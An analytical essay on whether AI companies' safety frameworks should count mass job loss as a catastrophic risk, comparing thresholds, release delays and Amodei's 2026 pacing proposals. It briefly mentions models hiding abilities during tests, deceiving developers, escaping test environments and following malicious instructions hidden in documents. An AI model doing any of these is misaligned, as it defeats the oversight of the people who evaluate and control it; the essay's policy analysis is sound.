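In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people would fight back long before they lost all influence. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including the forces that make disempowerment worse but leaving out those that might slow it down. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be highly skilled professionals, who could be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, so one country's failure would not have to spread to the others. The European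 Union, for example, may be better placed to absorb job losses because of its tradition of protecting workers.

His historical examples are not very reassuring. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The machine-breakers also lived in an economy that still needed their labour, so their descendants could organise again and win the right to strike. If AI leaves people with less leverage each year, resistance is most likely to succeed early on, when the harm is still mild and many people see no reason to resist.

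Knowing about the danger may not be enough to stop it. Duvenaud compares it to a world war that everyone can see coming but nobody manages to prevent. A country that automated more slowly to protect its people might fall behind its rivals. He concedes that AI could also help people coordinate, and says it's not at all clear which effect would be stronger.

Any time to respond would be more useful if people knew what to look for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with chatbots for signs of disempowerment, such as people coming away with a distorted view of reality. This is a different problem from a government that no longer needs its citizens, and the study describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022,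 whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, this would be a clear warning, even if unemployment were still low. It would not show that the government had stopped serving its people, since Norway's government has large oil revenues and still serves its citizens.

### What this means for a developer

Under this argument, mass job loss becomes a permanent catastrophe only if displacement lasts, institutions stop serving most people as a result, and people cannot reverse the change. As a made-up example, suppose a developer gives the first a 30% chance, the second a 20% chance if the first happens, and the third a 20% chance if both do. The chance of a permanent catastrophe by this route is then 1.2%. That is small compared with the 30% chance of lasting displacement, but too large for a company that already plans for unlikely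 disasters to ignore.

A developer that finds numbers of this size plausible should count enduring displacement among catastrophic risks. It should not count temporary displacement, however painful, because people regain their leverage when employers need them again. Temporary job losses could still make a catastrophe more likely. Amodei warns that the effects on jobs may force society to face AI's other dangers amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. A government could also use a severe but temporary slump as an excuse to seize lasting power.

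The argument also makes it harder to separate two of Amodei's five classes of risk, economic disruption and the use of AI to seize power. Job losses could make seizing power easier by leaving ordinary people unable to resist a small group that wants to rule them.

Even if mass job loss could become a catastrophe, a developer shouldn't necessarily treat a model that replaces accountants like one that helps to make a biological weapon. Nobody can tell at release whether the lost jobs will come back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes job displacement in its account of how people might gradually lose control. It concludes that much of this risk would have to be managed after release, by shaping how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

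A developer can still decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down, such as workers displaced from several large occupations at once failing to find new jobs. It would have to act before it was certain the losses were permanent, because by then workers might have lost much of their leverage to demand a change.

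## Which risks can stop a release under the companies' rules

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule that would slow it down once job losses reached a certain level. Both companies' safety frameworks have rules for biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's also has one for cyberattacks. These rules work in much the same way. The company names a danger, tests its models for the ability that would create it, and sets a threshold. It decides in advance what it will do if a model crosses that threshold, such as adding safeguards or halting work.

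OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is a typical example. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the danger is that AI could make it easier for terrorists to make known weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in making them than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI may then release it only with strong safeguards against misuse. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be sufficient.

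Crossing a threshold therefore rarely blocks a release permanently. People inside the company judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders makes a recommendation, senior management can reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, classified the Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks and set out the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

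OpenAI's rules also let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar protection, a clause highlighted in the critical forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

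Anthropic's rules used to be stricter on this point. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a release only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The current version, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

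Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in only two situations, and both require it to have a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its rivals with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic also promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but it doesn't promise a delay just because a model could help make such a weapon.

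A company can always do more than its rules require. When Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026, it made clear that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported such a decision in November. In principle, Anthropic could also hold back a model because of job losses, but it has not promised to.

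### What the frameworks cover

The table compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's entry describes the version of September 2025.

| Framework | Dangers with thresholds | What happens at a threshold | Economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Safeguards and published risk reports; a promise to delay in two situations | No threshold for jobs, but "catastrophic risk" includes destabilised global systems |
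| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High: safeguards or tighter security. Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | No threshold for jobs, but very large economic damage counts as severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; faster AI research; loss of control | Release only after a review finds that the remaining risk is acceptable | No threshold for jobs |

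A company can consider a danger important without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, yet Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that make such attacks too easy.

Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk is broad enough to include some kinds of job loss. It covers the most severe harms from AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". If unemployment stayed very high in many countries and governments began to fall, that would probably count. However, Anthropic hasn't set a threshold for such job losses, and it says it handles non-catastrophic risks through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

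Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". This most naturally means that it prioritises some catastrophic risks over others. The phrase doesn't establish that Anthropic puts all of them above unemployment, and Amodei's essays contain no explicit ranking of the two either.

Job losses might still matter in another part of the policy, the risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. If a new model made accounting firms much more productive and they laid off a third of their staff, Anthropic could count the productivity as a benefit, but nothing in the policy requires it to count the layoffs as a harm. Leaving them out of the comparison would make the release look better than it was.

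### OpenAI's criteria applied to mass job loss

OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about how it chooses which dangers to track. It tracks an ability most closely if the resulting risk meets five criteria, and it sets thresholds for each of these abilities. OpenAI has not published an assessment of job loss against the criteria. The table is an attempt at one, with separate entries for a temporary wave of layoffs and enduring displacement.

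| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Temporary layoffs | Enduring displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Met | Met |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Met if lost wages count | Met if lost wages count |
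| Net new | Not possible with tools from about 2021 | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm felt immediately, or no feasible remedy | Probably not met | Disputed |

Job loss could easily be large enough to qualify as severe. If 2% of the US labour force, about 3.4 million people, lost jobs paying $60,000 and were out of work for a year, they would lose $204 billion in wages. Those lost wages are less clearly economic damage than $204 billion of equipment destroyed in a cyberattack, because the workers' former employers would save money and might produce more than before. The economy as a whole could grow while these workers became poorer. OpenAI doesn't specify whether to subtract employers' gains from workers' losses.

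Measurement is a bigger obstacle. If a test showed that a model could do 90% of an accountant's work, the number of accounting jobs would still depend on how much demand for accounting grew, as in Amodei's Jevons remark. There could be mass layoffs or no job losses at all. A test of biological knowledge can't predict how many terrorists will use a model either, but more help for terrorists always makes things worse, whereas even the direction of the effect on jobs can be uncertain.

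Whether a harm is net new depends on how one describes it. A temporary rise in unemployment isn't, because recessions put millions of people out of work long before 2021. But the harm would be net new if software could replace people in most office jobs at once, including the new jobs they might move to.

The last criterion is the clearest reason to exclude temporary layoffs. OpenAI presumably had in mind disasters that leave no time to respond, since its examples are attacks and a sudden acceleration in AI's abilities. Temporary layoffs build up over months, and governments can respond with unemployment benefits and public spending. On a very literal reading, they might still meet the criterion, because someone who loses a job feels the harm immediately.

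Lasting job loss is harder to exclude, because even a slow harm can qualify if it cannot be remedied. It does not qualify if governments can use taxes to replace lost incomes, as Amodei thinks, but it could if governments lose their incentive to do so, as Drago and Laine fear.

OpenAI's framework has a second list, called Research Categories, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all the criteria. OpenAI promises to study these abilities and develop better tests for them. The list includes a model's ability to work alone for long periods, copy itself, hide its abilities during tests, and help with nuclear weapons. It doesn't include the ability to replace workers. Failing the criteria could explain why job loss has no threshold, but it wouldn't explain this omission, because the list is meant for abilities that don't meet all the criteria.

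OpenAI sometimes handles harm to society outside its framework. When it introduced the 2025 version, it moved the risk of large-scale persuasion by AI to other policies, including limits on using its products for political campaigning. It could argue that job losses also belong outside the framework. Google DeepMind made the opposite choice that September, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Manipulation can cause harm gradually, over many conversations, so the companies evidently disagree about whether a diffuse harm can have a threshold.

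OpenAI appears to have kept the five criteria into late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and in September it still used the framework's Critical threshold to classify Astra. The changes described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and release, and none would add job loss to the framework.

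### Why a test for replacing researchers is not a test for job loss

Some thresholds seem to be about jobs because they compare AI models with human workers. Anthropic will consider its automated-research threshold met if its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it would help researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. OpenAI's Critical threshold is either an AI research scientist better than any person, or a speed-up, sustained for several months, that fits about 20 weeks of 2024 progress into four weeks.

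The companies set these thresholds because AI that does AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. OpenAI warns that new abilities and risks might appear faster than its staff could identify and control them. Anthropic expects that the other threats in its policy could "develop very quickly". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* quotes Google DeepMind's concern about the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". None of the three companies cites job losses among researchers as a reason.

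An AI system could count towards Anthropic's threshold even if it costs more than the employee whose work it does, as long as the cost is within a factor of five. If a research engineer costs the company $1 million a year, a system that did the same work for $4 million could count, although no company would lay off the engineer to save money. The policy concerns whether Anthropic could get much more research done by running many copies, even at a high price.

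Anthropic's threshold can also be met without any layoffs, if AI doubles the speed of progress. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, which makes training nine times as effective. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough to double the rate, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

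AI could also take over much of the researchers' work without the company crossing this part of the threshold. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not consider progress dramatically accelerated if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if new ideas became twice as hard to find and AI doubled the speed of finding them, the overall pace of progress would stay the same, even though many researchers might lose their jobs.

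OpenAI's stated goals also show that it doesn't regard replacing research work as the danger. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of its three main goals. The company also wants people to stay involved in how AI improves itself. A sufficiently good automated researcher would cross the Critical threshold, so OpenAI is aiming for something that its own rules would require it to stop and secure. A model that reaches only the High threshold for self-improvement needs tighter security, but that part of the framework doesn't require additional safeguards before release.

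### A threshold based on a forecast

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for a doubling of progress. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two judgements are compatible because the later one was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a particular model.

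Outside evaluators thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold earlier. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's own wording that the company had crossed the threshold.

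The public can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also warns that much of this evidence could support more than one interpretation. AP (2026) reported the main result, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy uses a somewhat different baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research.

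The way Anthropic reached its decision is important for the question of jobs. It looked at a trend across the company, made a forecast, and applied the threshold on that basis, without waiting for one model to fail one test. Forecasting the US labour market would be harder, because Anthropic can observe its own research far more closely than it can observe other employers. But it has shown that a company can use a safety framework to respond to a danger that builds up gradually and that no single model causes.

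### What governments could block

California's law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, excludes job losses more firmly than the companies' voluntary rules do. Its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage are far below OpenAI's, but the financial threshold counts only property damage, which doesn't include lost salaries. Layoffs that cost workers $204 billion would fall outside the definition even if they happened in a single incident.

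Companies don't have to copy this definition into their own rules. Anthropic deliberately uses a broader meaning of catastrophic risk in its policy and handles California's SB 53 in a separate document. OpenAI also has a separate document for SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice on AI. Either company could add job losses to its voluntary framework without waiting for California to change the law.

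SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose how they address catastrophic risk. Anthropic wants governments to go further. Its Advanced AI Framework, which accompanied Amodei's June 2026 essay, would require qualified third parties to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. According to Amodei, the tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the others. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

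Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model's release only if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas. A regulator that found a new model safe in all four would have to allow its release, even if it also found that the model would probably put a million clerks out of work. The government could still respond to the job losses with the taxes, subsidies and income support in Anthropic's separate economic proposals.

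Amodei wants strict limits on the government's power to block AI models, to prevent political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His concern is reasonable, because almost every useful model does some work that people are now paid to do. A government that could block any model that threatened jobs could therefore block almost any model. It might approve one from a friendly company and reject a similar one from a critic.

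His proposals changed in November, but they still did not make job losses a reason to block a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The speed limits resemble an earlier proposal in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that a developer work out how fast it could safely improve its models and commit not to go faster. Employment could factor into such a limit, but both proposals are about safety.

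### Whether job losses belong in the rules

The best reason to leave job losses out of these rules is that the usual safeguards would not work. A company can train a filter to refuse requests for help with a pathogen and still sell the model to accountants. But it can't filter out the requests that threaten accountants' jobs, because those are the requests accountants and their employers are paying for. Screening customers wouldn't help either, since a firm that cuts staff is a legitimate customer. Without a workable safeguard, the company could only make the model worse or hold it back.

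A threshold for job losses would also be hard to set. If a developer decided to stop at a million lost jobs, it would have to separate the jobs lost to its own model from those lost to rivals' models, high interest rates or a weak economy. The losses would build up across the economy after the release, and by the time they appeared in government statistics, withdrawing the model might achieve little because employers could switch to another one.

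Companies can also argue that it isn't their place to decide whether protecting jobs justifies withholding a model. Holding one back might save some people's jobs, but it would also deny other people cheaper legal advice or medical care. An elected government has a better claim to make that choice than an AI company. Anthropic argues on its *Policy* page that only governments can support workers comprehensively through an economic transition, just as only they can set rules for the whole industry.

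These are good arguments against an automatic ban on models that replace workers, but less convincing reasons to leave jobs out of the frameworks altogether. Vagueness hasn't stopped the companies from setting thresholds before. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing additional risk reports, and it kept a threshold for automated research.

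The frameworks also include responses much milder than stopping a release. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biological weapons, the company has to halt development and also help improve public policy and pandemic preparations. Anthropic promises to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to new biological threats. A developer could make similar promises about jobs even if it had no filter that would prevent job losses.

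The argument that governments should decide is also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's proposal, which would prevent governments from using the new power to block releases over job losses. Amodei can reasonably reply that taxes and income support are better tools and harder to abuse. But those tools take time to set up, and he complains that Congress moves far too slowly for AI. If governments are to decide, they need to know about coming job losses early enough to act.

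A duty to warn would help with this and would be easier to defend than a ban. For example, Anthropic could promise to tell the US Department of Labor 90 days before releasing any model that can do most of the work in five large occupations for less than half what employers now pay. Its staff could test for this before release without predicting exactly how many people would lose their jobs. The Department could then prepare support for workers in those occupations, or find out whether employers planned to replace them.

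Such a warning would also advertise the model to every employer in those five occupations. A developer might therefore be tempted to exaggerate the result, so outside evaluators would have to confirm it. A rival that made no such promise could release a similar model during the 90 days, so the duty would work much better as a law that applied to every frontier developer.

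## What has delayed or restricted releases in practice

Anthropic has held back or restricted its models several times. In the best-documented cases, it cited safety, security or competition between developers, not jobs. The last two decisions in the table affect how the company builds models, not when customers can use them.

| When | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Held back the first Claude for about six months | Doubts about its safety, and reluctance to start a race |
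| May 2025 | Released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards | The model might help someone make a biological or similar weapon |
| 2026 | Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Autumn 2026 | Paused the general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse needed to improve |
| November 2026 | Put off training its next model by at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |
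| November 2026 | Stopped using new frontier models to improve their successors for the first 14 days | To slow AI's part in building better AI |

The 2022 delay was partly meant to avoid starting a race, which shows that release decisions can depend on more than a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that delays a release because of how competitors might respond could also delay one because of how employers might respond.

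When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not established that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. It added filters that screen requests and answers during use, and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Six days later, Axios published Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Anthropic had restricted the model over a danger it was unsure about, while its chief executive responded to the danger to jobs by warning the public.

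Anthropic's biology filters annoy legitimate customers, but the company is evidently willing to make its product worse for some paying users when the danger is a biological weapon. In a CBS interview on 13 September 2026, translated into Chinese by 龙 in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei said biology students complain that they can't use the model. He said he would rather put up with mockery than wake up to find that someone had used Claude to kill people.

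Anthropic placed a stronger restriction on Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model exploited thousands of flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic never released it widely, according to Leath (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. However, Anthropic counted a later model in the same line, Claude Mythos 5.2, as released by November. Holding back a model like this makes sense even if rivals will soon match it, because software companies can use the time to repair the flaws. A few months' delay would help accountants less if a model could take over their work, since few of them could retrain that fast.

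### The delays of late 2026

Anthropic has paused releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that this has delayed some launches. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and plans to wait longer if its progress on safety and security is still unsatisfactory by then.

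Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior people working on model capabilities, to alignment, security and safeguards. This is a considerable sacrifice for a company competing with other developers, so it is stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than another essay would be.

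Anthropic's six-week halt may set it back more than the length suggests. The company has been developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a complete six-week halt would lose roughly as much progress as a twelve-week halt would have then. The halt is partial, though, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report, quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

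Investors did not seem alarmed when Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rise doesn't support the idea that investors would punish any delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence because the shares had been volatile since their debut and had dipped below their issue price the week before.

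### Office products that shipped

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for ordinary office work, in January 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. A user gives Cowork access to a folder, where it can read, edit and create files. Anthropic first offered it as a research preview to its highest-paying individual subscribers and warned them that it might delete files or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. Anthropic was cautious about this release, but its concern was damage to customers' files.

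At the end of that month, Anthropic added plug-ins that adapt Cowork to fields such as law, finance and sales. Amodei had just published *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he named law and finance among the fields he expected AI to disrupt.

Within days, on 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, each fell by more than 10%. The falls show that investors expected the plug-ins, or products like them, to do work that customers were already paying for. But investors were judging the future profits of companies that sell information and software to offices, not how many people those offices will employ. For example, a law firm may cancel a subscription and keep all its lawyers.

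Anthropic claims to take jobs into account when it designs products. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the company constantly looks for new ways for people and AI to work together that give people "as active a role as possible". He doesn't name a product that Anthropic changed or delayed for this reason. An active role also helps safety, because people can catch the system's mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that many of them keep their jobs, since one accountant might supervise work that used to occupy five.

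Companies don't always explain their release dates, and one that shelved a product to protect jobs might never announce it, so the public record can't rule out that a developer has done so.

### Three speeds and the dangers they affect

A call to "slow AI down" can refer to how fast models improve, how fast companies release them, or how fast employers adopt them.

The speed of improvement matters most for loss of control. A model can deceive its developer, escape its test environment or help to build a more capable successor before any customer has used it. Keeping the model off the market doesn't reduce these dangers if the company keeps using it internally, so a pause on releases can't replace Anthropic's other two measures, the training delay and the 14-day wait.

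The 14-day wait slows research only slightly. If a new model would make research 20% faster, researchers who keep using the old one for 14 days lose 2.8 days of progress at the old rate. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and with a 90-day wait they would lose 18 days. He calls Anthropic's shorter wait an experiment that may be extended, and argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one. The Straits Times sees the gap between Anthropic's wait and the one Amodei wants as a sign of how much commercial pressure the company is under.

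Misuse depends more on the speed of release. Terrorists or hackers can't use a model that hasn't been released to them unless they steal it. Release is also the speed that developers control most directly, because they can choose their customers, limit what those customers may do, or wait for better filters.

Job losses depend most on how quickly employers adopt AI. An insurer that buys a capable model still has to connect it to company records, satisfy regulators and decide whom to hold responsible for mistakes. Anthropic can influence adoption through its prices and advice to customers, but employers make most of the decisions.

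The three speeds affect each other. Faster improvement makes lasting displacement more likely, because a bookkeeper who spends two years retraining as a paralegal may find that AI can do that job too. Adoption also affects catastrophic risk, because an AI system that goes wrong can do more damage once hospitals and power companies depend on it. And if a company slows its releases while its models keep improving, the gap between its internal and public models grows, so the next release may be a much bigger shock to employers and workers.

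Anthropic's measures in late 2026 slowed model improvement and release, and may have delayed some job losses as a side effect. The company has also proposed that governments slow layoffs by giving employers financial incentives to keep staff. This would change how employers use AI without delaying model releases.

### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building its successors, which he says has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer, and the attack by OpenAI's agents.

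He doesn't think a slowdown would have made sense in 2023, when more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a pause. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these behaviours, so he thinks researchers could now use extra time well.

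His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors face legal obstacles to coordinating with each other.
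3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that everyone is complying.

Amodei's essay lists economic disruption third among serious risks, after loss of control and misuse, but doesn't give it as a reason to slow down. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have. If that work finished sooner than he expects, the reason to slow down would disappear, even if millions of workers were still looking for new jobs.

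He leaves some room for other concerns when he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would allow more time for public debate, which could well be about jobs. But that extra time would be a welcome side effect of his plan, and none of the three steps depends on the debate's outcome.

### Who agreed, who objected and what followed

Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, while President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. The support required little of Altman and Musk at that point, since only Anthropic had committed to the first step.

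Karpf agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and called the race between a few lightly regulated companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. He objected to letting those companies police themselves, particularly Anthropic, which he thought was winning. The leading company would benefit most if everyone slowed down together and kept their places. This is a reason for governments to set the pace. Amodei agrees that they must be involved, and said in the CBS interview that companies couldn't settle safety standards, or possibly the timing of releases, without them.

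Amodei rejected a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. He told CBS that a ban would give up AI's medical benefits and that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would develop the technology anyway. He said that slowing down meant testing each generation of models properly, and that Anthropic would not stop releasing more advanced ones.

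By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. His proposals for federal law now included requiring risk assessments when companies start using a frontier model internally, which would cover dangers that arise before release.

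Some people who share his worry about catastrophe thought this was far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the views of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the group would want research to resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

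In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that Anthropic's example raises standards enough to justify the company's part in the AI race. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says it doesn't always. He also thinks that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, "leaving the economic and social impacts". If he is right, a developer may do all the safety work asked of it and still release a model that puts many people out of work.

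### From "willing to at least try" to slower deployment

Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in a statement in early June 2026, before Amodei's essays on pacing, when AI seemed close to being able to develop itself. When ABC News asked him about it, Amodei said that "we should be willing to at least try". Leath reports that he set two conditions: all the relevant companies and countries, including America's adversaries, would have to agree, and everyone would have to be able to verify that the others were complying. He added, "I don't trust China at all."

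On 30 November he sounded much more negative, writing that he still thought "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, in a post on X, he again said that a global pause was worth trying. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him calling the chances that China would join "very low" and adding "but we should try". He said the US industry should not pause by itself.

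These statements are mostly compatible. Amodei can consider a pause infeasible and still think governments should try for one. Calling a pause "undesirable" is harder to explain. In November he gave three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. A verifiable pause that included China would address the first reason, but the other two would still apply. He may think a year or two of safety work is worth the delay to medical progress, as he does when he argues for slowing down.

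Amodei considered a general slowdown more realistic. He expected democracies to adopt controls that also constrain China, and China to limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists measures he had in mind, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In an optimistic scenario, this approach would give safety researchers another one or two years.

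The Reuters report does not mention jobs. The remark about employment comes from two very short news items that paraphrase Amodei differently. In 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, he says that deployment may need to slow down because of the risk to employment. In EconoTimes's version, he says that employment risks may constrain how fast companies deploy AI in the United States. The Chinese version is close to a recommendation, while the English one could be a prediction that worried voters or employers will obstruct deployment.

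If the Chinese version is accurate, Amodei was treating job losses as a reason to slow AI's spread, which he had not done in his September essay. It is also unclear whether "deployment" refers to Anthropic releasing its models later or to employers introducing them more gradually. Neither news item mentions a product that Anthropic would hold back or a level of unemployment that would make it do so. So far, the remark commits the company to much less than the pause on releases over misuse.

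### A model that passes every safety test

Suppose a developer has built a model that can do all the work of a junior financial analyst and has passed every safety test for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer could sell it to everyone at once, release it in stages, or keep it for internal use.

The numbers in this example are made up. There are 90,000 junior analysts, and each stays in the job for three years, so every year 30,000 leave and 30,000 graduates replace them. The developer charges $20,000 a year for each post the model takes over, and employers use the model as soon as they can. In the second option, the developer licenses the model for a third of the posts each year.

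| Choice | Jobs over three years | Safety | Revenue over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone at once | 60,000 layoffs; 90,000 graduates not hired | Undetected faults reach every customer | $5.4 billion |
| Phase in over three years | No layoffs; 90,000 graduates not hired | The developer can find faults while the model has fewer users | $3.6 billion |
| Use only inside the company | No change yet | No misuse by customers, but possibly faster AI research with less public scrutiny | None from sales |

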